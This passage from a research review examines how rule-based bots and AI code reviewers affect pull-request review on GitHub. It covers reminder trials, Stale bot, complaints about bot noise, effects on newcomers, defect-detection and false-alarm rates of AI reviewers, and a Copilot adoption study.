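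Microsoft later extended the fuller version to 8,000 repositories, where 71.5% of its 210,000 reminders received a positive rating. Developers still accepted the reminders, but Microsoft had no control group this time and so couldn't confirm the time savings.

Meta's trial found much smaller effects. Its NudgeBot messages the reviewers most likely to respond when a change has had no activity for 24 hours. *Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (2022) reports that, in a trial with over 30,000 engineers, time in review fell by 6.8% and time to a reviewer's first action by 9.9%. The drop in time in review only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). Meta (2022) adds that the share of changes waiting more than three days fell by 12%.

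Microsoft's trial averaged over overdue pull requests only, whereas Meta's averaged over all changes, most of which never needed a reminder. The trials also assigned reminders differently, which may matter. Microsoft randomized individual pull requests, so one reviewer could have some with reminders and some without. If she put off those without reminders to deal with the others, the trial would exaggerate the benefit. Meta randomized clusters of engineers, which reduces this problem.

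Reminders might also speed up reviews by making reviewers careless. Meta checked how long reviewers spent looking at changes and found no significant difference. Microsoft's main measure is the time until an author merges or abandons a pull request, so a shorter time doesn't always mean that more work was accepted.

### What happens when a bot closes inactive requests

In June 2016 DefinitelyTyped, a large open-source project, declared "bankruptcy" and closed every unresolved pull request from before May. Stale bot, released the following year, automates such closures but gives a warning first.

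*Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development* (Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues, 2023) followed 20 large open-source projects from a year before they adopted Stale bot to a year after. It used the same regression discontinuity design as the coverage-bot study.

The bot helped clear the backlog. In the first month, projects closed 15% more unmerged requests than the earlier trend predicted. Over the year, requests that maintainers eventually merged got their first review 21% sooner, perhaps because maintainers could concentrate on the promising ones. But by the end of the year, projects had merged 24% fewer requests than the trend predicted, and 14% fewer people were contributing each month.

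These figures are shortfalls against a forecast. The projects were still merging more requests each month, but the number was growing more slowly. The 20 projects were among the busiest on GitHub, and their growth might have slowed without the bot, especially if maintainers installed it because they could no longer keep up. Like the coverage-bot study, this one had no comparison group that could rule this out.

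Khatoonabadi and colleagues' study has an advantage over the coverage-bot study because it did not hold the number of newly opened requests constant, so its results would reflect a loss of newcomers. Such a loss may even be why merges fell short.

The bot more often warned about or closed pull requests that came from newcomers, made complex changes or had long reviews. It applies the same time limit to everyone, but newcomers' requests are more likely to stall, and newcomers most need a reply. The researchers suggest that frustration with the bot may explain the loss of contributors, but they did not ask those who left.

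Projects with large backlogs did not use the bot more aggressively. The blockchain project Solana had 27 open requests when it adopted the bot and set the limit at 15 days. The bot warned about 66% of its open requests each month. Nixpkgs, a software collection with over 2,000 open requests, set the limit at 180 days and never let the bot close any.

A time limit also applies regardless of why a pull request has stalled. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (2026) found many reasons, including failing tests, missing feedback, and uncertainty about whose turn it is. It recommends that bots identify the obstacle and contact the person who can remove it. The fuller version of Nudge does something similar, so Microsoft's trial gives the recommendation some experimental support.

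### Low priority, distrust or the kind of change

All three explanations predict that bots' pull requests will wait longer than people's, so an overall comparison of the two groups can't show which explanations are right. Testing each one requires a study that varies one factor and holds the others fixed.

Researchers can compare different changes from the same bot to see whether the kind of change matters. Some Dependabot requests show a compatibility score, the percentage of test runs in other projects that passed after the same update. A study by He and colleagues found that maintainers merged 30% of updates with a score below 80%, and 80% of those with a perfect score. General distrust of Dependabot can't explain that difference. But only 3.4% of requests had a score, and maintainers may have been responding to failures in their own tests rather than to the score.

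In the same study, security updates took longer to merge on average than regular updates, even though 73% of surveyed developers said they gave security updates higher priority and maintainers merged slightly more of them. This suggests that people aren't slow only because updates are unimportant. In projects that had set up Dependabot's regular updates, the median wait was the same for both kinds, so a minority of very slow security updates raised the average there. A better test would compare a bot's updates with the same updates made by hand in the same project.

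Testing for distrust of the bot itself requires the opposite design, in which researchers randomly submit identical changes under a bot's name or a person's. Brown and Parnin cite work by Murgia and colleagues on question-and-answer sites, where bots that posed as people were more effective. For pull requests, *Autonomy Is An Acquired Taste* used interviews and a survey with short hypothetical scenarios. Developers generally preferred personable bots with little autonomy, while more experienced developers tended to prefer more autonomous ones. Scenarios can keep the proposed change fixed while varying the bot, but they measure stated preferences rather than merge decisions. Of the three explanations, distrust of the bot itself has the least direct support. The suspicion that Mirhosseini and Parnin describe is mostly fear that an update will break something, which would apply to a human's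 update too.

Low priority is the easiest explanation to test, because a reminder changes how much attention a request gets without changing its author or content. The trials at Microsoft and Meta show that inattention delays ordinary work as well. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) also shows this. When Meta picked one likely expert for changes that authors had assigned only to a team, time in review fell by 11.6%. When a whole team is responsible, each member can assume that someone else will do the review, which also seems to have happened with the student team's bot. A similar trial could assign a named reviewer to some dependency updates at random. If those reviewers merged the updates promptly, neglect was the problem. If they promptly refused them, they objected to the update or the bot, and randomizing the author's name as well would show which.

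## What maintainers and contributors say about bot noise

Activity records show when people ignored a bot or stopped commenting, but not what they thought of it. When researchers asked maintainers and contributors about the bots, the most common complaint was noise.

*Don't Disturb Me* (Wessel, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account. It draws on interviews with 21 people about the bots they had dealt with on pull requests. Eighteen were maintainers, six of whom had also built bots, and three were only contributors. The researchers identified 25 problems in the interviews, including the cost of hosting a bot and the difficulty of finding a suitable one. Twelve of the 21 people mentioned noise, more than any other problem.

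### How a comment becomes noise

The researchers used the interviews to develop a theory of the causes and effects of noise. Something makes a bot behave annoyingly, and people perceive the behavior as noise. The noise overloads them with information, which disrupts their conversations and work. All ten interviewees who later commented on the theory thought it was accurate, though some suggested additions.

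| Link in the chain | What interviewees described | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The bot's design or default settings | 4 |
| Cause | A failure in the bot | 4 |
| Cause | An unforeseen problem when a project installs the bot | 3 |
| Cause | Problems while developing the bot | 3 |
| Annoying behavior | Too many actions, or badly timed ones | 8 |
| Annoying behavior | Long, dense comments | 5 |
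| Annoying behavior | Tasks that nobody wanted | 4 |
| Aggravating factor | Several bots in one project | 8 |
| Effect | Information overload | 7 |
| Effect | Disrupted conversation | 6 |
| Effect | Disrupted work | 5 |
| Response | Measures to cope with the noise | 6 |

A bot can be annoying even when it works as intended. One interviewee said that a coverage bot posts a comment by default, although many developers would prefer a pass-or-fail status with a link. A maintainer explained that outages also cause trouble, because when Stale bot recovers from one, it posts every comment it missed and closes every overdue pull request at once. Installing it has a similar effect, because it comments on the whole backlog of inactive requests. The maintainer may want those comments, but everyone else who follows the project gets them too.

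A short, friendly comment can still be disruptive if it is badly timed. The same maintainer gave the example of a bot that welcomes contributors. When the bot posts within a second or two of a change, the developer is still looking at the page and gets no notification. If the message appears three minutes later, the developer has moved on, gets a notification, assumes that somebody has a question, and goes back to the page to read the bot's greeting.

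Repetitive bot messages are easy to find in public projects. Wessel and Steinmacher (2020), in *The Inconvenient Side of Software Bots on Pull Requests*, describe a bot that checked commits against conventions and posted a separate comment for each commit in a pull request. They also quote a contributor to the text editor Atom who received about 20 notifications a day from one bot and couldn't find a way to ignore them.

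Whether a comment counts as noise also depends on who reads it. A detailed report may help a newcomer but annoy a maintainer who has seen it many times. Interviewees disagreed about whether the detail helps newcomers. One thought wordy bots were for novices, while another worried that newcomers would find even one or two comments noisy because of their size.

Having several bots makes all of this worse, even if none of them is excessive alone. One interviewee had worked on a project with 30 bots, each posting on its own schedule.

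A bot's report can appear between a maintainer's question and the contributor's answer, and people miss human comments among the automated ones. Bot messages also disrupt work because developers have to open a notification to find out whether a person or a bot sent it. One interviewee described spending five minutes working out that a message was spam. These problems add up for people who already get a lot of messages. Wessel and colleagues cite research by Goyal and colleagues in which active developers typically received dozens of notifications a day.

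Some people change the bot's settings so that it posts less often or not at all. After contributors complained, one bot developer rewrote the bot's messages and changed when it could post. The research group later designed a mediator bot to combine other bots' messages into a summary. Other people stop watching the project, which ends the interruptions but also means they no longer hear about human comments.

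Wessel and colleagues also cite a model by Jones and colleagues in which overloaded people first reply only to simpler messages and eventually stop taking part. The model suggests that the slow decline in human comments after projects adopted coverage bots may be partly due to people no longer paying attention. But the decline was very small, and the idea can't be tested with the interviews.

### What 127 maintainers wanted and what they noticed

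Most maintainers who use review bots seem to like them. For *What to Expect from Code Review Bots on GitHub?* (2020), Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues emailed 1,960 maintainers who had merged pull requests both before and after their project adopted a review bot. Only 127 (about 6.5%) answered.

When asked why they had started using the bot, 31 respondents said they wanted to give developers better feedback, 30 wanted to reduce their own effort, and 22 wanted to keep test coverage high. Some wanted to give every contributor the same feedback, or to stop repeating the same remark on each pull request. Five hoped the bot would improve relations between people, and one of them wrote that "an automatic answer by a bot isn't taken personally."

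When asked what had changed, 33 respondents said they had less manual work, 20 said the bot enforced better code, and 16 said reviews were faster. One, like the practitioners in the coverage-bot study, explained that contributors fix basic problems before a maintainer first looks at the code. Twenty-three reported no change.

Maintainers also said in the survey whether they agreed with five statements about their project since it adopted the bot. There was no statement that a majority agreed with.

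| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests close faster | 41% | 28% | 31% |
| Pull requests get more comments | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| More pull requests are merged | 28% | 39% | 33% |
| Fewer pull requests go unmerged | 25% | 41% | 34% |
| Contributors open more pull requests | 12% | 48% | 40% |

Wessel and colleagues measured a rise in merges and a fall in rejections in their coverage-bot study, but most respondents reported neither. The most common statement was that pull requests close faster, although the measured time to merge rose by 29%.

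Maintainers may have been judging speed by their own workload. If a bot asks for the missing test, the maintainer spends less time on the pull request even if it stays open longer. Two respondents did notice that merging took longer. One attributed this to the time needed to write tests, and the other didn't think the delay was bad. The answers about comments are hard to compare with the measurements because respondents may have counted the bot's own comments, which the coverage-bot study didn't count.

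The group's earlier study, *The power of bots*, showed a similar mismatch. Maintainers said bots were useful, but the researchers found no consistent difference in comments, commits, changed files or time to close after projects adopted bots.

### How common the complaints are

Only one of the 127 survey respondents mentioned noise, compared with 12 of the 21 interviewees. Part of this difference comes from the questions. Interviewees answered a question about the problems bots cause, while survey respondents answered one about what had changed and so could talk about the benefits.

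The two studies also recruited different people. To find interviewees, the researchers advertised on Twitter, wrote to people who had posted there about GitHub bots, and emailed people from projects that used at least three bots. Their sample probably overrepresents people with strong opinions and projects with many bots. The survey, by contrast, probably overrepresents people who favor bots, because it went to maintainers whose projects had adopted one, and some of them must have chosen it themselves.

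So neither the 57% from the interviews nor the under 1% from the survey is a reliable estimate of how many developers have a problem with noise. Interviews are much more useful for learning how noise causes problems. These showed that a bot's greeting is harmless after two seconds but a nuisance after three minutes, which a count of notifications would not have revealed. But we can't estimate from interviews with 21 people how many hours developers lose to noise, or whether the loss outweighs the work that bots save.

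Emoji reactions give a rough, larger-scale picture of how people respond to bots. Farah, Spaenlehauer and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploratory Study of Reactions to Bot Comments on GitHub*, collected about 49 million comments from 2020. People had reacted to 8.9% of human comments but only 0.18% of bot comments. Thumbs-down made up 14.5% of the reactions to bot comments, compared with 2.2% of those to human comments.

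The low reaction rate could mean that people ignore the bots, or that they read the comments but see no point in giving a machine a thumbs-up. The thumbs-down figure is more informative because it varies so much with the bot's job. It was 65% for Stale bot, whereas the bot that welcomes new users got an unusually large share of hearts. People seem to object to particular things bots do more than to bots in general. The researchers describe their data as comments on issues (bug reports and other discussions), so the figures may not hold for pull requests.

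A newer study, *Patterns of Bot Participation and Emotional Influence in Open-Source Development* (Vaccargiu, Lai and colleagues, 2026), found a more positive pattern. The researchers used a language model to estimate the emotions in human comments from ten projects connected with the Ethereum cryptocurrency platform. In 1,511 discussions, they compared human comments made before the first bot comment with those made after the last one. The average gratitude score rose by 42%, from about 0.06 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average confusion score fell by 19%.

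This is weak evidence that bots improve the mood. Discussions often open with a question and end with thanks whether or not a bot takes part, and the researchers didn't run the same comparison on discussions without bots. Their significance test doesn't help much, because it checks whether the difference between earlier and later comments is greater than zero. Their measure of difference can't be negative, and any two sets of comments will differ a little. Still, if bots regularly left people confused or irritated, one might expect some sign of it in these averages.

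### What bots are like for newcomers

Contributors have less say than maintainers over which bots a project uses, and most of the evidence so far comes from maintainers. The main exception is the survey in *The power of bots*, which reached 205 contributors and only 23 maintainers, according to Wessel, Zaidman and colleagues in *Guidelines for Developing Bots for GitHub*. Contributors complained of poor or incomprehensible feedback, and some did not know how to interact with the bots.

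Bot feedback can be correct but hard to use, for example a comment that test coverage fell by half a percent. A maintainer knows this means "add a test for the new code," but a newcomer may not know what coverage is, whether half a percent matters, or which test is missing. One interviewee in *Don't Disturb Me* said that developers then have to ask a human to explain, which makes work for the maintainers the bot was supposed to help.

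Newcomers often hear from a bot before they hear from a person. In the Ethereum projects, when both a bot and a person responded to a pull request, the bot responded first 70% of the time. The median first response took 34 minutes for bots and almost 16 hours for people, according to Vaccargiu and colleagues. A fast response helps contributors who are waiting to find out whether a change works, but it also means that a newcomer's first impression of the project may be an automated list of faults. In the survey of 127 maintainers, two said that bots intimidate newcomers, and one of them had seen newcomers close their own pull requests after a bot commented.

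Rejection by a bot is harder to accept. *Autonomy Is An Acquired Taste* asked 12 open-source developers how they would feel in a hypothetical case where a bot immediately rejected their pull request. One said newcomers would feel much worse about it than others, and said of a rejected first contribution, "I'm done with this project." Another objected mainly to a bot that rejects a change without explaining what is wrong. A third was happy for bots to review code and find fault with it.

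The maintainers who liked impersonal feedback and the developers who disliked impersonal refusals may not disagree. It helps that nobody has passed judgment on the contributor when a bot reports a formatting error, but if the bot closes the pull request, the contributor may conclude that nobody at the project cared enough to read it.

Rule-based bots are also hard to argue with. They can respond to set commands, but a contributor has to know the commands, and explaining why the bot is wrong has no effect. Wessel and Steinmacher describe a pull request in the Concourse project that Stale bot marked as inactive three times while people were still working on it. A maintainer finally added a label to stop the bot. A newcomer usually doesn't have permission to add labels and would have had to ask a maintainer.

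Friendlier wording might help, but opinions differ. *Autonomy Is An Acquired Taste* also showed pairs of invented conversations with bots to 56 people. In one pair, a bot asked a new contributor to sign a legal agreement. Thirty-nine people preferred the version that thanked the contributor first, and 13 preferred the plain one. When the bot had to explain that a pull request broke the project's rules, the preference was much weaker, at 28 to 23. But an interviewee in *Don't Disturb Me* found thanks from a machine less sincere, and the *Guidelines* advise developers to avoid overly human messages. Experience may explain some of the disagreement. Most of the 56 were students and only ten could name a bot they had used, so their preferences may be closer to those of newcomers than of maintainers.

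None of these studies tracked newcomers to see whether those who received bot comments returned less often. The nearest evidence is from Khatoonabadi and colleagues, who found that projects had fewer contributors after adopting Stale bot, but a coverage report may not have the same effect.

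## Which findings should carry over to AI reviewers

A result about coverage bots should apply to AI reviewers only if its cause is still present. Causes that lie with the people who read the comments are still present, since a badly timed comment interrupts a developer whatever software wrote it, and a maintainer with an hour for reviews still has only an hour. But some results depend on the tool itself. Contributors act on a coverage report partly because the number is almost always right and the fix is obvious, both of which may be untrue of an AI reviewer's comment.

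One developer whom Wessel and colleagues interviewed for the coverage-bot study worried that "we can get a bit overdependent on bots". People may trust an AI reviewer too much because it explains its mistakes in fluent prose, or they may trust it less after a few false alarms.

### Six predictions

The older studies suggest six predictions, some with much better support than others.

1. Projects that adopt an AI reviewer will handle more pull requests, whether by merging or refusing them, but will not accept them faster. In the coverage-bot study, merges and time to merge both rose. Early feedback lets contributors repair weak requests before a maintainer sees them, but the repairs take time and the maintainer still has to decide. Xu and colleagues argue that instant feedback may also attract more submissions, which would lengthen the queue. A clear fall in time to merge for comparable requests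 would refute the prediction, as would no rise in the number handled. The support is shaky, since the studies of GitHub Actions did not find the same pattern.

2. Human discussion will move to other subjects and may shrink. Eight of the 12 interviewees in the coverage-bot study said that the bots changed what developers talked about, for instance because maintainers no longer had to ask for missing tests. AI reviewers mostly point out defects and suggest code improvements, so people should write fewer comments of those kinds and relatively more about design and purpose. If the mix of subjects stayed the same after adoption, the prediction would be wrong. A change in the number of comments would not settle it, because disputes with a bot can add comments. One interviewee had longer discussions because he had to ask engineers which test would satisfy the bot.

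3. As automated comments on a pull request multiply, developers will ignore a larger share of them. The interviews about noise are the main source, and the mechanism is limited attention. The prediction fails if developers address the same share of comments on busy and quiet requests, provided that the changes are of similar size and the comments of similar quality. Quality matters here because a reviewer that posts ten comments has probably included weaker ones than a reviewer that posts two, and developers would be right to skip those.

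4. Pull requests written by machines will wait longer than people's, even if an AI reviewer has already commented. Wyrich and colleagues found a large gap of this kind for earlier bots, and the reminder trials suggest that neglect is part of the reason. An automated review does not make any particular person responsible for the decision. Equal waits for similar changes would count against the prediction. Coding agents may be an exception, because a developer who asked for the change can press for an answer.

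5. Developers will act on narrow, checkable findings more often than on open-ended advice. One interviewee said of a coverage bot, "It gives me clear instructions", and was therefore very likely to act. A contributor who adds the missing test sees the number rise and knows the job is done, whereas "consider simplifying this class" has no such end point. The same should hold among an AI reviewer's own comments, so that reports of a specific crash lead to more changes than suggestions about structure. Equal addressed rates would refute this. No older study compared the two kinds of comment directly.

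6. Human reviewers will look where the tool points and look less carefully elsewhere. Interviewees said that maintainers who trusted a coverage bot asked fewer questions, and that some would reject a request outright if coverage fell. A reviewer who is short of time will probably start with the flagged lines and may take silence about the rest as a good sign. An experiment could refute the prediction by showing that reviewers find just as many unflagged problems with the tool's comments as without them. Repository records cannot show where anyone looked, so this prediction has the thinnest support in the older studies.

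### The case against transfer

Much of the older evidence describes reactions to very limited tools, such as coverage bots, which cannot find bugs. If an AI reviewer regularly points out serious bugs, developers may read ten of its comments as willingly as two, and maintainers may merge sooner because they have less to check themselves.

AI reviewers can also answer questions. A newcomer who did not understand a coverage bot's report had to ask a maintainer, but can ask an AI reviewer to explain its comments. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* found that only between 0.2% and 4.7% of CodeRabbit's comments on pull requests from five coding agents were replies to somebody who had mentioned it. The share might be higher where a human wrote the code and wants to learn from the review.

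A coverage bot leaves the contributor to write the missing test, which probably accounts for some of the delay in merging. An AI reviewer can point out a problem and also supply the corrected code, so someone only has to check it.

Finally, AI reviewers keep improving, whereas a coverage bot does much the same job from one year to the next. A study of AI reviewers may therefore describe a product that no longer exists by the time the study is published.

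### How many defects AI reviewers find

The best evidence for these objections comes from a test by Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects and gave AI reviewers the pull request that had introduced each one, without saying that it contained a bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half had surfaced later. The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, included the known bug among its top five findings 71.9% of the time. With Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, the figure was 47.7%.

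The paper also reports that humans alone caught 50% of the bugs, and that humans and the best AI reviewer together would catch 82.1%. The 50% follows from how the researchers built the sample, so it does not measure how good human reviewers are. The 82.1% is that 50% plus the bugs the AI reviewer found in the other half. The AI reviewer found 64.2% of the bugs that surfaced later, which is more informative because human review had missed all of them.

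The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines alone, and they fell as changes grew larger. On 800 further tasks from two large private codebases, performance dropped by up to 25.5%. In those codebases, 23% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines alone, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Human reviewers were better at catching maintainability problems.

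Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, report much lower success. They traced 174 known defects in Python projects back to the pull requests that introduced them, and the best AI reviewers found about a third. But the two benchmarks roughly agree where they overlap, with GPT-5 mini finding 34% of these defects and 33% of the later-surfacing bugs in Yang and colleagues' test. The set-ups differed, but newer models probably account for much of the gap between the headline figures.

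Pereira and colleagues also tested a commercial product, Gemini Code Assist. Language models rated 78% of its comments useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A project that judged its AI reviewer by how helpful the comments seemed could therefore fail to notice how many defects it missed.

### How often they are wrong

Yang and colleagues did not count false findings. Claude Opus 5 listed about six findings per review, and the researchers checked only whether any of them matched the known bug. The findings that didn't match could be real problems or mistakes.

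Two other studies gave AI reviewers both correct and faulty code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django, a web framework. All 90 passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The study varied the model and its effort setting, which controls how much work the model does before answering. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra read each program eight times, and a program counted as flagged if any reading found a problem serious enough to block it.

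| Code under review | Reviewer | Faulty code flagged | Correct code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django patches | Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 55% | 6% |
| Django patches | Claude Haiku 5.5, medium effort | 36% | 20% |
| Short Python functions | GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30% | 16% |
| Steps of scientific programs | GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 73% | 36% |

Models can also err much further towards false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) summarizes a test by Mahmud on hardware designs, in which all but one of twelve models missed at most 3.5% of faulty modules, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

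Even a low false-alarm rate matters when most code is correct. Suppose 167 of 1,000 patches are wrong, the proportion Shen and colleagues calculated for Django patches that had passed the usual tests. Opus at high effort would reject about 91 of the wrong patches and 48 of the correct ones, so roughly one in three of its rejections would be a mistake. With Haiku at medium effort, nearly three in four rejections would be mistakes.

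The labels "faulty" and "correct" are uncertain. For 32 of the 55 wrong Django patches, the bug report may not have required what the stricter tests checked, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted them. Dong found that the wording of the task also changed the results. When the instructions presented the whole scientific problem instead of one step, the same reviewer flagged 69% of the correct code, partly because code for one step did not solve the whole problem.

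Models may also remember the answers to tests built from public code. Given only the bug reports, Opus 5.5 reproduced 67% of the changed lines in the official fixes, not counting lines that appeared in the reports. Remembering the fixes did not seem to help it review. It accepted 71% of the wrong patches when its memory of the fix seemed decisive, and 46% otherwise. It might accept a wrong patch because the patch resembles the fix it remembers, but differences in difficulty could also explain the gap.

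AI reviewers find defects that no coverage bot could, which makes the prediction about slow merging less certain. But if a third of a tool's rejections are wrong, someone has to check every rejection, so the predictions that depend on people's limited attention should hold at least as well as they did for coverage bots.

### When the reviewer shares the writer's blind spots

A reviewer built on the same model that wrote a change may misread the requirement in the same way and approve the mistake. Coverage bots had only a mild version of this problem. A contributor who misunderstands a requirement can write a test with the same misunderstanding, and the bot will report that the code is covered.

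*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues on statistical grounds that a second check reduces errors greatly only if it fails independently of the first. If two checks each miss 30% of defects and their misses are independent, only 9% of defects will get past both. If they always miss the same defects, 30% will get past both, and the second check adds nothing. Models from one family share much of their training, so they should fall somewhere between these cases. One developer quoted in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) had the same worry, expecting that "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it."

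AI products often review AI-written pull requests. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* counted 208,145 AI-written pull requests with a review from the same product and 45,269 with a review from a different one. We can't tell from these records whether the reviewers missed the writers' mistakes, because the records don't include the underlying models or the true defects.

The most direct test comes from *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solved 116 programming problems, then reviewed their own solutions and each other's. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a corrected version.

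| Writer | Reviewer | Passing before review | Passing after review | Failures fixed | Working solutions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |

GPT-5.5 fixed almost two-thirds of its own failures, so it was not blind to most of them. Claude fixed few of its own ten failures, but GPT-5.5 fixed no more of them, so those problems may just have been hard. Claude fixed more of GPT-5.5's failures than GPT-5.5 did, which could mean that GPT-5.5 has blind spots or that Claude is the better programmer. In the last row, GPT-5.5 broke 13 working solutions while fixing three failed ones, which shows the danger of letting a reviewer rewrite code.

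In Dong's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed scientific programs it had written itself and caught 46.9 percentage points fewer of the faulty ones than GPT-5.6 Terra did. Self-review may not explain the whole gap. Haiku 4.5 also flagged less of the correct code, 18% compared with Terra's 36%. It is a weak reviewer of other authors' code too, and found the fewest bugs of the ten models in Yang and colleagues' test.

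Haiku also wrote the short functions, and Dong tested a stronger model from the same company as a reviewer on them. This stronger Claude model's blocking rate for faulty programs was 26.4 points lower than GPT-5.6 Terra's. But when Dong counted every finding, including those not rated serious enough to block, the Claude model had reported something in 59% of the faulty programs and Terra in 35%. The Claude model also reported something in more of the correct programs (34% against 19%). Its lower blocking rate was therefore at least partly due to a different threshold for blocking, rather than to missing faults.

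*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews of 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors in total. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces shared 52% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared about 41%. A mixed pair, with one review by the writing model and one by a different model, found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the writing model. However, two reviews by the other company's best model did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. On code alone, the writing model had the best overall score. Planted errors are also a poor test of blind spots, because the writing model inserted them on instruction instead of making them unknowingly.

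*Broken by Default* (2026) tested models on 89 samples of their own code that a theorem prover had shown to be insecure, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. This figure is hard to interpret without safe samples for comparison, because a model that called every sample vulnerable would have scored 100%.

These tests make a complete shared blind spot unlikely, but they can't show whether there is a partial one, because the reviewers also differed in ability or strictness. A better test would have two models of similar ability review their own code and each other's, then compare how many of each writer's mistakes each reviewer finds at the same false-alarm rate.

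A second model would still miss some mistakes. In Dong's test on short functions, reviewers from three model families all missed the same 57 of the 110 faulty programs. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of those 57, the written specification did not settle the correct result. A maintainer who knows what the project needs could catch such a mistake, but another model reading the same specification would have to guess.

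## What changed when projects adopted AI reviewers

Some predictions drawn from rule-based bots concern things GitHub records, such as how many pull requests maintainers handle and how long merging takes. In the largest test so far, Xu and colleagues studied the first year of GitHub's Copilot reviewer. Once Copilot began reviewing their pull requests, maintainers handled about 10% more requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. Copilot-reviewed requests from human accounts merged slightly faster than requests without a Copilot review, while Copilot-reviewed requests from bots merged more slowly.

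These results fit the older studies, which led us to expect more requests and no clear gain in speed. We are much less certain that Copilot caused them, because AI-written code was spreading quickly in the same months.

### How a comparison group helps

The coverage-bot study followed only projects that adopted a bot. A difference-in-differences design adds a comparison group that did not adopt one. Suppose adopters go from 20 to 26 requests a month, while other maintainers go from 20 to 24. Four of the adopters' six extra requests would probably have come anyway, so the estimated effect is two requests a month.

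The method compares changes, so the two groups can start at different levels. But it assumes that without the tool, the adopters' numbers would have changed by the same amount as the other group's, which is called the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can check whether the groups followed similar trends before adoption, but that check can't detect any other change that affected adopters when they adopted the tool.

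Xu and colleagues applied the design to maintainers of 3,937 open-source projects, written mainly in Python. All had at least 100 stars, which are users' bookmarks, and were still active in February 2026. A maintainer counted as an adopter from the first time Copilot reviewed a pull request that he or she was handling. There were 689 adopters and 1,902 maintainers who never had a Copilot review, and the data run from March 2024 to February 2026. The model is:

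*y* = β · Copilot + maintainer effect + month effect + ε

Each observation is one maintainer in one month, and *y* is the logarithm of one plus an outcome. "Copilot" is 0 before adoption and 1 afterwards, so β is the estimated effect of adoption. The maintainer effect controls for lasting differences between maintainers, and the month effect controls for anything that affects them all equally in a given month, such as a holiday.

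Maintainers adopted at different times (a "staggered" design), so Xu and colleagues used a method by Callaway and Sant'Anna that compares adopters only with maintainers who have not yet adopted. A simple regression would also compare later adopters with earlier ones. If the effect on the early adopters were still growing, that growth would be subtracted from the estimated effect on the later adopters.

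### More requests, and a surge that faded

| Outcome per maintainer and month | Coefficient (standard error) | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|
| Requests handled | +0.099 (0.036) | 10% more |
| Requests from human accounts | +0.079 (0.037) | 8% more |
| Requests from bots | +0.053 (0.015) | 5% more |
| Review comments per request | +0.131 (0.039) | 14% more |
| Lines added per human request | −0.152 (0.061) | 14% fewer |
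| Files changed per human request | −0.413 (0.145) | 34% fewer |
| Lines added per bot request | +0.037 (0.015) | 4% more |

The percentages for requests are rough because adding one to each count before taking the logarithm matters a lot when counts are small. A coefficient of 0.099 takes a maintainer from 20 requests a month to about 22, an increase of close to 10%, but from one request to 1.2, an increase of 21%. The sample average corresponds to only about 1.4 requests a month, where the increase is a quarter of a request. Most of these maintainers rarely handled bot requests, so "5% more" could mean a much larger proportional increase from a tiny base.

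The paper's definition of review comments does not exclude those that Copilot wrote. If the count includes them, some of the 14% increase comes from Copilot's own comments and is not evidence that people discussed the code more.

The pattern also changed over time, which the averages don't show. Pull requests from human accounts jumped in the first month after adoption, soon returned to their earlier level, and eventually fell below the comparison group's. Requests from bots rose steadily. Xu and colleagues suggest that contributors welcomed the new reviewer at first, then increasingly let automated accounts write and submit code.

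### Did Copilot cause the increase?

The first-month jump may partly result from how the study defined adoption. A maintainer might handle two requests in most months and ten in March. If Copilot reviews a random tenth of them, its first review is most likely to fall in March because March has more requests. The data would then show a surge at adoption and a quick return to normal, even if Copilot changed nothing. The researchers excluded each maintainer's first Copilot-reviewed request to reduce this kind of bias, but the other nine requests from March would remain in the data.

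This would not explain why human requests later fell below the comparison group, or why bot requests kept rising. The researchers' explanation also has a problem. Coding agents opened only 1.7% of the requests in their data, so most bot requests came from rule-based bots, and a bot that updates dependencies can't take over a contributor's work on a new feature. A simpler possibility is that projects that were automating their reviews also switched on more of the older kinds of automation. The study also counts AI-written code as human if it was submitted through a person's own account.

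Xu and colleagues describe Copilot's release as a natural experiment, but people had to subscribe and choose to turn the reviewer on. People who pay for AI reviews may well start writing code with AI at about the same time. The month effect accounts for the general spread of coding agents, but not for a faster spread among Copilot's adopters. The researchers got similar results when they excluded project owners' work on their own projects. This check addresses the problem of owners reviewing their own submissions, but not the wider problem that adopters chose to use the reviewer.

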